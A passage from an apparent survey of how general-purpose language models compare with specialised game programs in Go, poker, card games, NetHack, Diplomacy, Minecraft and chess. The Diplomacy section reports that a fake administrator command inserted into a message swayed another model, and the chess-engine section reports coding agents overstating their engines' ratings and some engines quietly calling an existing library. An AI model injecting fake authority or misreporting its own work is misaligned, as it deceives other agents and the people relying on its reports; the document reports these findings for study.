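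The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved, and loses all the stones in it at once.

People can use the trick without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a Go server. The attack also worked against other leading Go programs, which suggests that the weakness is not limited to one network.

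KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such games to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others: training attacker and defender against each other in alternating rounds, and replacing KataGo's usual type of network with a transformer. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

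This is a problem for the idea of a ceiling, because no set of Elo ratings can fit all three results. Under the Elo formula, the attacker's 97% score against KataGo puts its rating about 600 points above KataGo's. KataGo's rating is far above any amateur's, yet the amateurs beat the attacker.

KataGo's rating therefore measures how well it plays against ordinary opponents, not against the opponent best suited to beating it. The rating is still a good enough ceiling for measuring chatbots that lose to Wally. It would be less reliable for a general-purpose model close to KataGo's level, because the model could learn the ring trick from published accounts and beat KataGo without being good at Go. A convincing test of parity would need several different opponents.

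### Poker: language models against one another

In February 2026 Game Arena added heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player form of poker that Libratus had played. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had ten general-purpose models play it, each starting every hand with 100 big blinds. Professional players helped write the prompt, which included instructions to play a balanced strategy and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits.

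The models played in blocks of 100 hands. Their prompts included the history of the block, with both players' private cards from every finished hand, so the models had a good chance to learn how their opponent played.

The researchers reduced the effect of luck by mirroring the deals. After each block of 100 deals, the two models played the same deals again with their seats and cards swapped, so a model that had been dealt good cards the first time played against them the second time. Each pair played 10,000 deals twice, or 20,000 hands, and the 45 pairs played 900,000 hands in all.

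| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Hands in which it chose to bet or call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 96% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | 55% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | 81% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 90% |

GPT-5.2 was the only model with a winning record against every opponent, and it won 57% to 76% of its matches against each. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of these models at chess, lost money. GPT-5.2 also came first in Vals AI's *poker agent* benchmark, in which 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. But there too, the models played only one another.

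GPT-5.2's margin of +46.6 big blinds per 100 hands is more than three times the 14.7 that Libratus won from professionals. This doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is the better player, because a winning margin in poker depends as much on the loser's mistakes as on the winner's skill.

If one player folds every hand and the other always raises, the folder loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average of 0.75 per hand. The raiser therefore wins 75 big blinds per 100 hands, five times Libratus's margin, without any skill. GPT-5 mini lost more than 75 big blinds per 100 hands, so it would have done better by folding every hand.

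Because one player's winnings are another's losses, GPT-5 mini's losses also raised the other nine models' results, by an average of 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5 mini accounted for 68% of the four losing models' total losses. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. A different choice of models would have produced different numbers and perhaps a different order.

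### Poker: language models against a strong program

Measuring an absolute gap requires a strong opponent that stays the same. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) used GTO Wizard AI, their company's specialised poker program. It learned from hundreds of millions of hands of self-play and computes a near-equilibrium strategy as it plays. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the computer poker champion of 2018, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands.

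Each general-purpose model played 5,000 hands without tools. The benchmark uses a statistical correction that removes much of the luck of the cards, so 5,000 hands are about as informative as 50,000 without it. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) later ran the test on GPT-5.5, which did better than any model in the original study.

| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI (big blinds per 100 hands) |
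|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| Slumbot (2018 champion program) | −19.4 ± 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 ± 10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 ± 7.5 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
| Folding every hand | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| Random actions | −284.9 ± 30.0 |

An evenly matched player would score about 0. GPT-4, from 2023, lost twice as fast as a player who always folds. OpenAI's models cut that loss by 90% in about three years. Provost and colleagues say that strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands in their usual games, so a loss of 13.2 to one opponent is still large.

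Results among language models can be misleading. Grok 4 finished third in Game Arena, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, but lost chips to GTO Wizard AI almost as fast as a player who folds every hand would. The two tests differed in other ways, such as stack sizes and the information about earlier hands. Still, a player can do well against weak opponents with a style that a strong opponent can exploit.

GPT-5.5 lost at a lower rate than Slumbot, although the difference is within the margin of error. The comparison is indirect because Slumbot played its match four years earlier, possibly against a weaker version of GTO Wizard AI. GPT-5.5's loss rate is also close to the 14.7 that the professionals lost to Libratus, but the professionals faced a different opponent, so this does not show that GPT-5.5 plays as well as they did.

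The benchmark may overstate how well language models play poker, because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponent and so a predictable player can lose less to it than to an opponent who does. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against random play but loses every round once an opponent notices the pattern. Provost and colleagues found patterns of this kind in the models' poker. GPT-5.3 re-raised an opening raise only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know when to fold.

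Some of the models' mistakes are more basic. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit, or the reverse. In one hand that Li and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 held a seven and a four with two more fours on the table, but reasoned as if it held a king and a queen that matched nothing on the table.

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* reports that models rely on rules of thumb, misunderstand facts, and choose actions that do not match their own reasoning. Li and colleagues suspect that models know the right principles but often apply the wrong one to a given hand.

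To test this, they wrote software that classifies the cards and the betting, picks relevant advice from a library by experienced players, and gives the model a short list of reasonable actions. With this help, GPT-5.5's loss fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The software alone, always taking the first action on its list, also lost 13.2, so the combination was better than either part.

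The result of 5.7 does not measure what GPT-5.5 can do unaided, because the advice contains much specialised knowledge. Taking the first action on the list is also a crude way to use the software. A simple program that chose more sensibly might have matched some of the improvement, so the experiment does not show how much of it came from GPT-5.5's judgement.

### Go and poker beside chess

| Game | Specialised systems first beat top humans | Best evidence on general-purpose models | Years behind |
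|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 | about expert level; would score about 1% against a strong chess network without search | 40 to 50 |
| Go | 2016 | GPT-4o lost 10–0 to a program from 1981 | at least 44 for GPT-4o in 2025; unknown for newer models |
| Poker | 2017 | GPT-5.5 loses 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI | about 8, judging by Slumbot |

How long ago specialised systems became superhuman does not predict the size of the gap. They became superhuman at Go and poker within a year of each other, but general-purpose models have come much closer to them in poker. The poker figure is the least certain of the three because it comes from results against a single opponent that does not exploit predictable play.

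Luck in the cards, which chess and Go don't have, also makes a gap in poker look smaller over a short match. Without the statistical correction, GPT-5.5's margin of error over a 100-hand match would be about 50 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5.5 could therefore expect to win roughly 40% of such matches against GTO Wizard AI, but fewer than 1% of 10,000-hand matches.

Very short tests can even rank the models in the wrong order. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), each model played 100 hands against Slumbot, and Qwen3-1.7B, a tiny model, came out further ahead against Slumbot than GPT-5 did.

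Part of the difference between the games is probably real, though. Poker hands are short and each one starts fresh, so a model that misreads its cards usually loses only that hand. In chess or Go, misreading a single position can decide a game of a hundred moves or more.

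## Games where no machine yet beats the best humans

In chess, Go and poker, specialised systems beat the best humans, and general-purpose models lag behind those systems. In some other games the best humans still play better than any machine, and the strongest machine has occasionally been a general-purpose model. The clearest example is Slay the Spire 2, a single-player card game that went on sale in March 2026. In October GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its runs at the hardest setting, while the best specialised bots won 14%. A new specialised system then won about 73%. The best humans win an estimated 95%.

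### Why some ceilings stay low

The strongest game programs learned from enormous amounts of practice. Some games make practice slow, and others make it hard to learn from.

In Slay the Spire 2, the player fights through about 50 floors of monsters and adds cards to a deck along the way. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026) puts a run with one of the game's characters at about 800 decisions. Only the final win or loss counts, and it depends heavily on which cards turn up, so a single run is weak evidence of whether any one decision was good.

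Suppose a better rule for choosing cards raises the win rate from 50% to 51%. If a developer plays *n* runs with each rule, the standard error of the difference between the two win rates is about √(0.5/n). For the one-point gain to be twice the standard error, *n* must be 20,000, or 40,000 runs in all. At an hour a run, that would take four and a half years without a break.

A fast simulator removes this obstacle. In *Amber Eye*, 8e9f describes a specialised engine for the original Slay the Spire that played 13.8 million games in about a month on a desktop computer. At that rate, roughly five games a second, 40,000 games would take about two hours. Most video games have no such simulator, so researchers have to run the game's code without its graphics or reimplement the rules themselves.

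Another advantage of two-player games is that in self-play the opponent is always about as good as the learner, so the learner wins about half its games at every stage. Chen and colleagues point out that a single-player game has no such opponent. A beginner at the hardest setting loses every run, and a program learns very little from that.

The best machine results in a game may also be weak just because few people have tried to improve them. Programmers have worked on chess for more than seventy years, whereas Slay the Spire 2 was less than nine months old when Chen and colleagues published their results.

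### StarCraft II and Diplomacy

StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only the parts of the map near their own units. DeepMind's AlphaStar, from 2019, first learned by imitating recorded human games. It then trained in a league of programs, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. It ranked above 99.8% of players on the game's official ladder, so about one in 500 still ranked higher.

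An earlier version had beaten two professionals 5–0 each, but it could view the whole visible map at once, while a human has to move a camera around it. Speed is a more basic problem for general-purpose models in StarCraft. A model that writes thousands of words before it acts cannot keep up with an opponent who acts several times a second, though it can write a program that does.

Diplomacy is slow enough for a language model, but its seven players, each controlling one European power, have to negotiate in private before revealing their orders simultaneously. Most attacks need another player's support, and nothing forces that player to keep a promise. A program trained only against copies of itself could learn to negotiate in a way that works on the copies but fails with people.

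Meta's Cicero, a Diplomacy program from 2022, learned from human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a 2.7-billion-parameter language model combined with planning algorithms. Cicero played 40 games in an online league and finished in the top tenth of players with more than one game. According to a 2024 analysis cited there, it owed this mainly to its strategy and much less to its communication. If so, a program with the same strategy and better negotiating skills might do better.

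General-purpose models could barely play Diplomacy in early 2025. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish a minimal version of the game, and o1-mini could not even attack another power's units.

Five months later, Duffy and colleagues got much smaller models to play complete games by giving them more help. For each unit, their harness finds the nearest enemies, the nearest supply centres (the places players compete to capture) and the shortest routes to them. It lists every legal order and prompts the model again when an answer is invalid. If the model still gives no valid order, the unit stays where it is. Even so, the game software rejected 6–14% of the models' orders.

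The wording of the instructions also affected how the models played. They often ordered their units to stay still, perhaps because their training data included little about Diplomacy strategy. Three rounds of increasingly aggressive instructions cut the share of these orders from 58.9% to 24.1% for Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Devstral-Small, a model of the same size, won three games out of ten with the original instructions and nine out of ten with the most aggressive ones.

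OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2 did best. Each played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, so the result mainly shows that they can beat a weak opponent. The two were about level when messages were allowed, but o3 was clearly better without them. The researchers suspect that in the games with messages, o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory.

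The models' skill at negotiation is even harder to judge. In a separate test, models had to persuade Mistral-Small to stop treating them as an enemy. Inserting a fake administrator's command into a message worked about as often as the best method of persuasion, though such a command would be unlikely to work on a person.

Duffy and colleagues included neither human players nor Cicero, so their results cannot show how far general-purpose models are behind Cicero. *DipLLM* (2025) compared a language model with Cicero, but the model was fine-tuned for Diplomacy, and the players could not talk to each other.

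### NetHack

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game in which the player has to fetch an amulet from the depths and escape with it, and death is final. A game lasts 10,000 to 100,000 steps, according to *AutoMem* (2026), with more than 200 possible actions and a new dungeon each time.

The game's length alone makes winning difficult. A player who made a fatal mistake only once in 10,000 turns would have about a 2.4% chance of surviving 37,140 turns, the length of one recent win.

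Experienced NetHack players can write some of the caution the game requires into a program. BotHack, a hand-written bot, won a game in 2015. In a 2021 competition, another hand-written bot, AutoAscend, finished well ahead of the bots trained by machine learning, but no entry won a game.

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) notes that a higher score in the game does not always mean progress towards winning, so a bot trained on the score can raise it without getting better at winning. Instead of using the score, the BALROG benchmark converts the depth and experience level a character has reached into the chance that a human who got that far would go on to win.

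On 21 September 2026 GPT-6 Astra won a game of NetHack on a public server, apparently the first win by a language model. Kenny had built a harness by hand for earlier models and reported in January that they struggled. This time Kenny wrote no code and let Astra build its own harness (*An LLM Beat NetHack*, 2026).

Astra's harness showed it the terminal screen with some added structure and let it send several key presses at once. Small helper programs did the tedious jobs, and the model kept notes in files. It could also consult outside material, including the game's source code.

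Astra nearly won on its first attempt and won on its third. One win in three attempts is compatible with a true win rate from about 6% to 79%. The best human players have won dozens of games in a row. Even at 79%, Astra would win every game in a given series of 24 only about once in 300 tries, so it is very probably well below their level.

BotHack's win came 11 years earlier, and that gap is the time to parity for a first complete win. Three games are far too few to show which of the two wins more often.

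### Slay the Spire and its sequel

The research group Epoch AI tests general-purpose models on Slay the Spire in a benchmark called SpireClimb. In October 2026, *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Ou and Chen, 2026) reported that models that could barely beat the game months earlier now won more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that this improvement took six months and that GPT-6 Astra had a win rate of 98%.

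The models play through the screen, so they have to find the right things to click as well as decide what to do. At the hardest setting they do far worse:

| Player | Slay the Spire | Slay the Spire 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best humans (estimate) | 85% | about 95% |
| Best specialised system | 90% (Amber Eye, one character) | 68–80% (AlphaDefect, six characters) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | no figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 35% |
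| Runs uploaded by players of all levels | no figure | 11–20% |

The original game is almost a decade old, and the models' training data includes a great deal of writing about it. Epoch AI added the sequel to check whether that explained their scores. Astra has a higher win rate at the sequel, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier, so this does not mean that Astra plays it better. Even so, a 35% win rate at a game only months old is hard to explain by memorised advice alone.

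In the original game, the best machine may now play at least as well as the best humans. Amber Eye won 90 games out of 100, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 94%. That range includes the estimated human win rate of 85%. Amber Eye has shown this level with only one character, the Ironclad. Like AlphaZero, it combines a neural network with search. It examines 262,000 positions per move, so a game takes 30 to 60 minutes. It does not know the random numbers that decide which cards come next.

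The strongest system for the sequel is AlphaDefect, built by Chen and colleagues, and it plays clearly worse than the best humans. It has a separate network for each character. At every decision, the network receives a record of each card, monster and item, along with the legal actions, and scores each action.

It learns by comparing what happens with what it expected. A second part of the network predicts the future reward, V. After each decision, the difference between outcome and expectation is

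δ = r + V(next position) − V(current position)

where *r* is any reward received at that step, such as 0.02 for reaching a new floor or 4 for winning the run. A decision in a fight gets credit for its own δ and, to a decreasing extent, for those that follow:

credit = δ₀ + 0.95 δ₁ + 0.95² δ₂ + …

This works less well for choosing a card. If the card helps 60 decisions into the next fight, that benefit counts for only 0.95^60, or about 5%, of its full value. AlphaDefect therefore treats choices made outside fights as a separate sequence, in which a whole fight is part of a single step. An effect three such choices later still counts for 0.95³, or about 86%.

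Chen and colleagues did not test this feature on its own, so its contribution is unknown. They did test the records, by continuing one network's training with parts of the records removed. Without the identities of cards, monsters and items, the network won none of 1,000 runs, while an unaltered copy won 57%. Without the game's own calculations, such as how much damage each card would do, its win rate was 8.3 percentage points lower than the copy's.

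AlphaDefect trained on the game's own code, which ran without graphics at 5,000 to 10,000 decisions a second. When it played the ordinary game on a public livestream, it won 645 of 866 runs, close to the 642.5 expected from its earlier results.

AlphaDefect's losses show how much hidden information matters. When it played the Defect character, 69% of its losses came in the final two boss fights. The researchers replayed 241 positions from just before those lost fights, with the random events redrawn. AlphaDefect won both fights from 41% of the positions, or 46% when it used search. A solver given every future event in advance won from 79%.

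Many of the lost runs could therefore still have been won. The experiment cannot show how many a better player could have won without knowing the future, but the human record suggests that many losses are avoidable. If the best players win 95% of their runs, they lose one in twenty, while AlphaDefect loses about one in four. Differences between versions of the game might explain part of this fivefold gap, but probably not all of it.

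Of 124 players who had uploaded at least 20 runs with the Defect, only three won 80% or more, which is about AlphaDefect's win rate with search. Like AlphaStar, AlphaDefect gets better results than nearly all human players but still falls short of the best.

### Minecraft and Pokémon

Minecraft has no fixed goal, but players usually count it as finished when they defeat the Ender Dragon. In October 2026, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu reported in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that four copies of Google's model had done this together in 27 hours and 14 minutes. The researchers believe this was the first time AI agents had completed the game on their own from start to finish.

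The agents played by writing 2,783 programs with Mineflayer, an existing software library for Minecraft bots, so they did not have to interpret pictures or use a mouse. The researchers gave them no roles or plan, and the agents coordinated through the game's chat and a shared memory. The world was random, but the difficulty was set to Easy.

The team died 605 times. It lost time and equipment but could continue, whereas in NetHack the first death would have ended the game. The fastest human players have finished Minecraft from a random world in under ten minutes, more than 160 times as fast as the team.

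The agents spent half their time on the last stage. They reached the dragon's home after 13 hours and 33 minutes, and then needed 13 more hours to destroy the ten crystals that heal it. Defeating the dragon then took only 40 minutes.

Fighting also seems to be the weak point on KradleBench, a Minecraft benchmark from November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but a human expert was far ahead in combat.

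Pokémon is an easier test, since children regularly finish the games and losing a battle sets the player back only a little. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, but it took hundreds of hours, and its harness read information about the map directly from the game's memory. Finishing such a game shows persistence more than skill, because a player can usually make up for poor decisions by spending more time.

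### Where general-purpose models have moved ahead

General-purpose models have outperformed the specialised systems of the time in at least two of these games, Slay the Spire 2 and Minecraft, but those systems were weak.

When Epoch AI published Astra's 35% win rate in Slay the Spire 2 in mid-October, the best specialised results at the hardest setting were far lower. The bot Spire Mentor averaged 14% over five characters in its developer's tests, although it ran 8,000 search simulations for each decision in a fight. Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, measured 8.8% when they ran Spire Mentor, and their own bots won about 8%. Spire Mentor's best result with any one character was 27%. A general-purpose model therefore seems to have reached a 35% win rate before any specialised system did, which would make the time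 to parity negative.

Astra's lead lasted about three weeks. AlphaDefect began its livestream on 5 November and won 100 of its first 131 runs. The project had three authors, and each of its six networks took between two and eleven days to train, using one or two consumer graphics cards for the learning. Specialised systems had evidently lagged because nobody had yet built a good one, not because the game was too hard for them.

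More computing power would probably not have been enough. Chen and Xie used the same basic learning method as AlphaDefect, also ran the game's own code, and trained on a similar number of decisions for most characters. Their bots still won about 8% of their games, though on an earlier version of the game. Design choices, such as how the network represents each card, probably explain the difference, and they can take several attempts to get right.

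AlphaDefect's lead over Astra also overstates the difference in their judgement. AlphaDefect receives exact records of the game and ready-made calculations, while Astra has to read the screen and click. The calculations were worth 8.3 points to AlphaDefect, which suggests how much such help can matter. Astra has never played with the same help, so its result under equal conditions is unknown.

The comparison is even looser in Minecraft. Earlier researchers trained specialised networks on gameplay, but none of these networks finished the game. Many had to work from images of the screen, while the Gemini agents could use Mineflayer to read the state of the world and control a player through code.

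The models probably also benefited from their training text. Faldor and colleagues list thirteen steps from starting with bare hands to killing the dragon, including finding a portal to another dimension and searching for an underground stronghold. If a program exploring at random had a one-in-ten chance of finding each step, it would complete all thirteen in one attempt out of ten trillion. A language model has information about the steps before it starts, because players have described them in many guides. The same is true of NetHack, whose players have written about its dangers for decades.

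Written knowledge is less useful in a fight, where the player must apply it quickly to a position that no guide describes. Kenny similarly says that a model playing NetHack can explain a danger well and then walk into it. General-purpose models are therefore most likely to lead in games where the main difficulty is knowing what to do and where specialised systems have had little useful practice. They lost that lead in Slay the Spire 2 as soon as someone found a good way for a specialised system to practise.

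## General-purpose models that write or use a specialised program

A general-purpose model can let a program choose some or all of its moves. GPT-6 Astra won at NetHack with the help of programs it had written, and the Gemini agents finished Minecraft by writing code. Such a model can gain specialised strength at a game in three ways: it can call an existing game program, its developers can combine it with a network trained on the game, or it can write its own game-playing program. The moves may be equally good in each case, but the skill comes from a different source.

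### Calling an existing engine

A chatbot with access to Stockfish can send it each position and play the move it returns. The chatbot then plays as well as Stockfish, but so would a short script that did the same. A match played this way tests only whether the chatbot can pass positions and moves back and forth without errors.

A language model has more to contribute when the task is not to find the best move. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter language model six chess tasks. One was to predict the move a human player had made, which is often not the move a strong engine would choose. The model could consult a chess network from the same family as the one inside QUEEN. The network returned a text list of its preferred moves and their estimated values.

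| What the model received | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| No engine, trained on the tasks | 34% |
| The network's reply as text, no training | 39% |
| The network's reply as text, trained on the tasks | 45% |
| The same text plus the network's internal activity, trained on the tasks | 53% |

After training, the model that received only text followed the network's first choice in 62–76% of cases on every task, whether or not the task called for it. The model that also received the network's internal activity varied its approach by task. When predicting human moves, it most often consulted the network and then chose a different move.

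When the researchers filled the same slots with the output of a plain board encoder, the model predicted only 39% of the moves, so the extra input alone does not explain the improvement. Reading a chess network's internal activity can therefore give a language model information that a short text summary leaves out. However, these tasks did not measure playing strength, and if the only goal is to win, a model can copy the engine's moves.

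### QUEEN: a language model joined to a chess network

Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN from two existing networks. Leela, the chess network, has 240 million parameters and represents a position as 64 units, one for each square. SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters, had little or no training in chess. New connecting layers feed Leela's internal activity into SmolLM3 at many points. The output of Leela's first layer enters just before SmolLM3's second layer, the output of Leela's second just before SmolLM3's fourth, and so on.

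SmolLM3 could not interpret this activity at first. The researchers froze both networks and trained only the connecting layers and a set of new tokens for squares and pieces. They used questions whose answers a program could check. Early questions asked which piece stood on a square, and later ones asked about legal moves. The hardest gave a sequence of up to eight moves and asked which captures or checks would then be possible.

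GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote explanations of 15,000 positions. The researchers removed explanations with illegal moves or mistakes and trained the joined model on the rest. It could now recommend a move and explain it, and it had a rating of 1782.

The remaining improvement came from seven rounds of training on the model's own analyses. Each round began with about 400,000 positions and followed the same steps:

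1. The model analyses a position and names three promising moves. If Stockfish judges all three to be mistakes, its own choice replaces the worst.
2. The model analyses the position after each of those moves. If one of these analyses recommends a mistake, the researchers drop the original position and start again from the one the model misjudged.
3. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, combines the analyses into a new explanation of the starting position, with instructions to add nothing new.
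4. A filter finds the first move at which the new line of play differs from the old one. It discards the new explanation if that move is illegal or if Stockfish rates it lower.
5. The explanations that remain become training data for the next version.

As in AlphaZero, each round trains the model to reproduce the results of its own search. The successive ratings were 1782, 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. The only drop, of 105 points, could be chance if each rating is based on 32 games.

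This strength did not come from GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers repeated the first rounds with explanations they generated from templates and Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation function. That version was rated 2115 at the start and 2497 after three rounds, when QUEEN was rated 2346.

Leela was essential, at least with this amount of training. Bhaskar and colleagues tested its contribution on the 1782-rated model, before the seven rounds:

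| Version | Full games | Tactical puzzles with a sound first move |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | rated 1782 | 73.9% |
| Leela removed, board described in text | lost every game | 9.7% |
| Leela kept, question training skipped | lost every game | 1.3% |

The last row shows that attaching a strong network is not enough, because the language model also has to learn to read it. Nobody tested whether the version without Leela would have caught up over seven more rounds. A language model can learn to play well from text alone, as Junkin and Nathanson's 2630-rated Llama model did, but that model learned from Stockfish's choices.

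Joining the networks let QUEEN express Leela's knowledge in words but lost some of Leela's playing strength. QUEEN is still about 290 points weaker than Leela playing alone, so its expected score against Leela is about 16%.

Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether QUEEN copies Leela's move and then adds an explanation. In 1,000 positions that each had at least five nearly equal good moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. This rules out exact copying but is weak evidence of independent judgement, because even a little noise would change the choice between nearly equal moves.

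The explanations are also less reliable than the moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, as judge, scored QUEEN's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts and its own 3.61. A model may favour its own style, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanations also scored higher than QUEEN's, at 3.30. QUEEN's playing rating therefore mostly measures the chess knowledge in Leela and Stockfish, and how much of it a small language model can use.

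### Search around a language model

A language model can also do the jobs that a game program normally does during a search. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2.7-billion-parameter model that has the same architecture as Google's Gemini but was trained only on game data, including 3.1 billion chess positions labelled with Stockfish's evaluations. Given a position and a move, the model writes out the new position, the legal moves and the estimated chance of winning after each.

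In external planning, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model to evaluate each new position. No chess engine checks that moves follow the rules. If the model returns text in the wrong format, the search avoids that branch. Such failures are rare, and the model's chosen move was legal in 99.9% of puzzle positions and in 99.6% of randomly generated boards unlike those in normal play.

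| Simulations per move | Estimated rating | Average time per move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | not given |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| 500 | 3131 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 729 seconds |

Search added at most 286 points, but at 2,000 simulations the model would need about eight hours for its half of a 40-move game. The ratings come from matches against Stockfish with two seconds a move, so they do not show how well the model would play under a normal clock.

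Schultz and colleagues trained a model to plan internally, without a separate search program. They turned search trees into text and taught the model to write out a whole tree, with its evaluations and final choice, in one answer. The prompt sets how many moves to consider at each point and how far ahead to look. In one example, the model initially rated a non-winning move highest, but found the only winning move after examining its top three candidates one step further. The model played better as the trees grew larger.

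By contrast, training on written-out searches made Dionisopoulos and colleagues' model worse. A likely reason for the difference is that the DeepMind model could track the board and evaluate positions before it learned to search.

The DeepMind model is a specialised system despite its architecture, since it cannot hold a conversation. Schultz and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to combining the same training with ordinary text in a larger model. Such a model could play chess at this level without calling a separate program, but its developers would have deliberately trained it to do so.

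### Writing the rules as a program

General-purpose models are often better at programming than at playing games, so Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a simulator for a game instead of choosing moves. Gemini used the rules in English and records of five games to write a Python program that lists the legal moves, updates the position and determines the result. Automatic tests compared the program with the recorded games and sent any errors back to Gemini to correct. Monte Carlo tree search then used the finished simulator to play, with 1,000 simulations per move.

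The researchers tested ten games, four of which they had invented so that the games could not have been in Gemini's training data. In nine of the ten, the simulator with search did at least as well as Gemini playing directly. In the five games without hidden information, including a new variant of chess, it clearly beat Gemini and was about even with the same search running on the true rules. Gemini could therefore describe these games exactly, even though it played them badly.

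After 500 calls to Gemini, the gin rummy simulator still predicted fewer than 80% of the test transitions correctly, apparently because the game's scoring is complicated. Even so, the player built on this simulator beat Gemini, which often forfeited.

The exception among the ten was Hand of War, an invented card game, where direct play did better even though the simulator was about 98% accurate. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) distinguishes a simulator that predicts accurately from one that is adequate for play. Suppose a chess simulator's only error is counting stalemate as a win. It would pass almost every test, because stalemate is rare, but a search using it would aim for stalemate and draw games it could have won.

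Here Gemini turned the rules into code, and the researchers supplied the search, which is the same for every game and needs no further training. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about search, provided that the simulator is correct. Neither result shows how far this approach is from the best specialised systems, because Lehrach and colleagues did not test their system against any.

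### Writing the whole player

In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write complete chess engines. The agents produced 34 engines between February and April 2026, in 17 main languages ranging from Java to Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The researchers supplied no chess knowledge. Their follow-up prompts addressed matters such as missing software or asked for a stronger engine without naming a method.

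The best engine, which Claude wrote in Java, was rated about 2095 in games against programs with known ratings. The median rating was between 1400 and 1700. Acher and Jézéquel say the strongest engines play like good club players or weak experts.

The agents overestimated their engines' ratings by 200 to 1,100 points because they tested them in too few games and at very fast speeds. Some stopped work early because of these overestimates. In one case, the researchers restarted work on an engine rated 1415 and replaced the agent's rating test with matches against two properly rated opponents. The engine's rating rose to 1798, at a cost of about $30. This was a single trial, but it suggests that some of the weakness came from poor testing rather than from what the agents knew about engines.

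A few engines also broke the rules by calling an existing chess library instead of implementing chess. Judging what a model can build therefore requires inspecting the code as well as counting the wins.

A much stronger engine came from an amateur project in June 2026. According to *Sable 1.6* (Hogarth, 2026), Claude wrote it in about a week under Hogarth's direction. Its search resembles Stockfish's, and its evaluation network learned entirely from self-play on a home computer. Training went through four generations, each using the previous network to label new positions.

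Hogarth estimates Sable's rating at about 3200 on CCRL's scale for fast games. This fits the reported results, in which Sable played 180 games against each of two opponents and scored about 54% against the one rated 3166 and 43% against the one rated 3252. Sable's successor, Onyx 2.0, is about 190 points stronger. Both would almost certainly beat any human.

Claude suggested most of the technical methods, including the search techniques and the network design. Hogarth set the goals, ran the training and the tests, and decided which changes were real improvements. The agents in Acher and Jézéquel's study handled these decisions badly. The self-trained network probably explains much of Sable's lead over their engines, but Hogarth's careful testing may explain some of it too.

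### One hour to write a StarCraft bot

Chess engines are among the best-documented programs. Writing a bot for StarCraft: Brood War, the 1998 predecessor of StarCraft II, is a harder test of programming than writing a chess engine. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), each model has one hour to write a bot in C++, which then plays without the model's help.

The models start with the source code of three simple demonstration bots, libraries for simulating combat and analysing maps, and a bot that can only gather minerals. They can play practice games and read the records, but have no internet access. Each model writes five bots, one per run. Every bot plays 18 games against each of 13 opponents, ten of which are competitive bots written by people.

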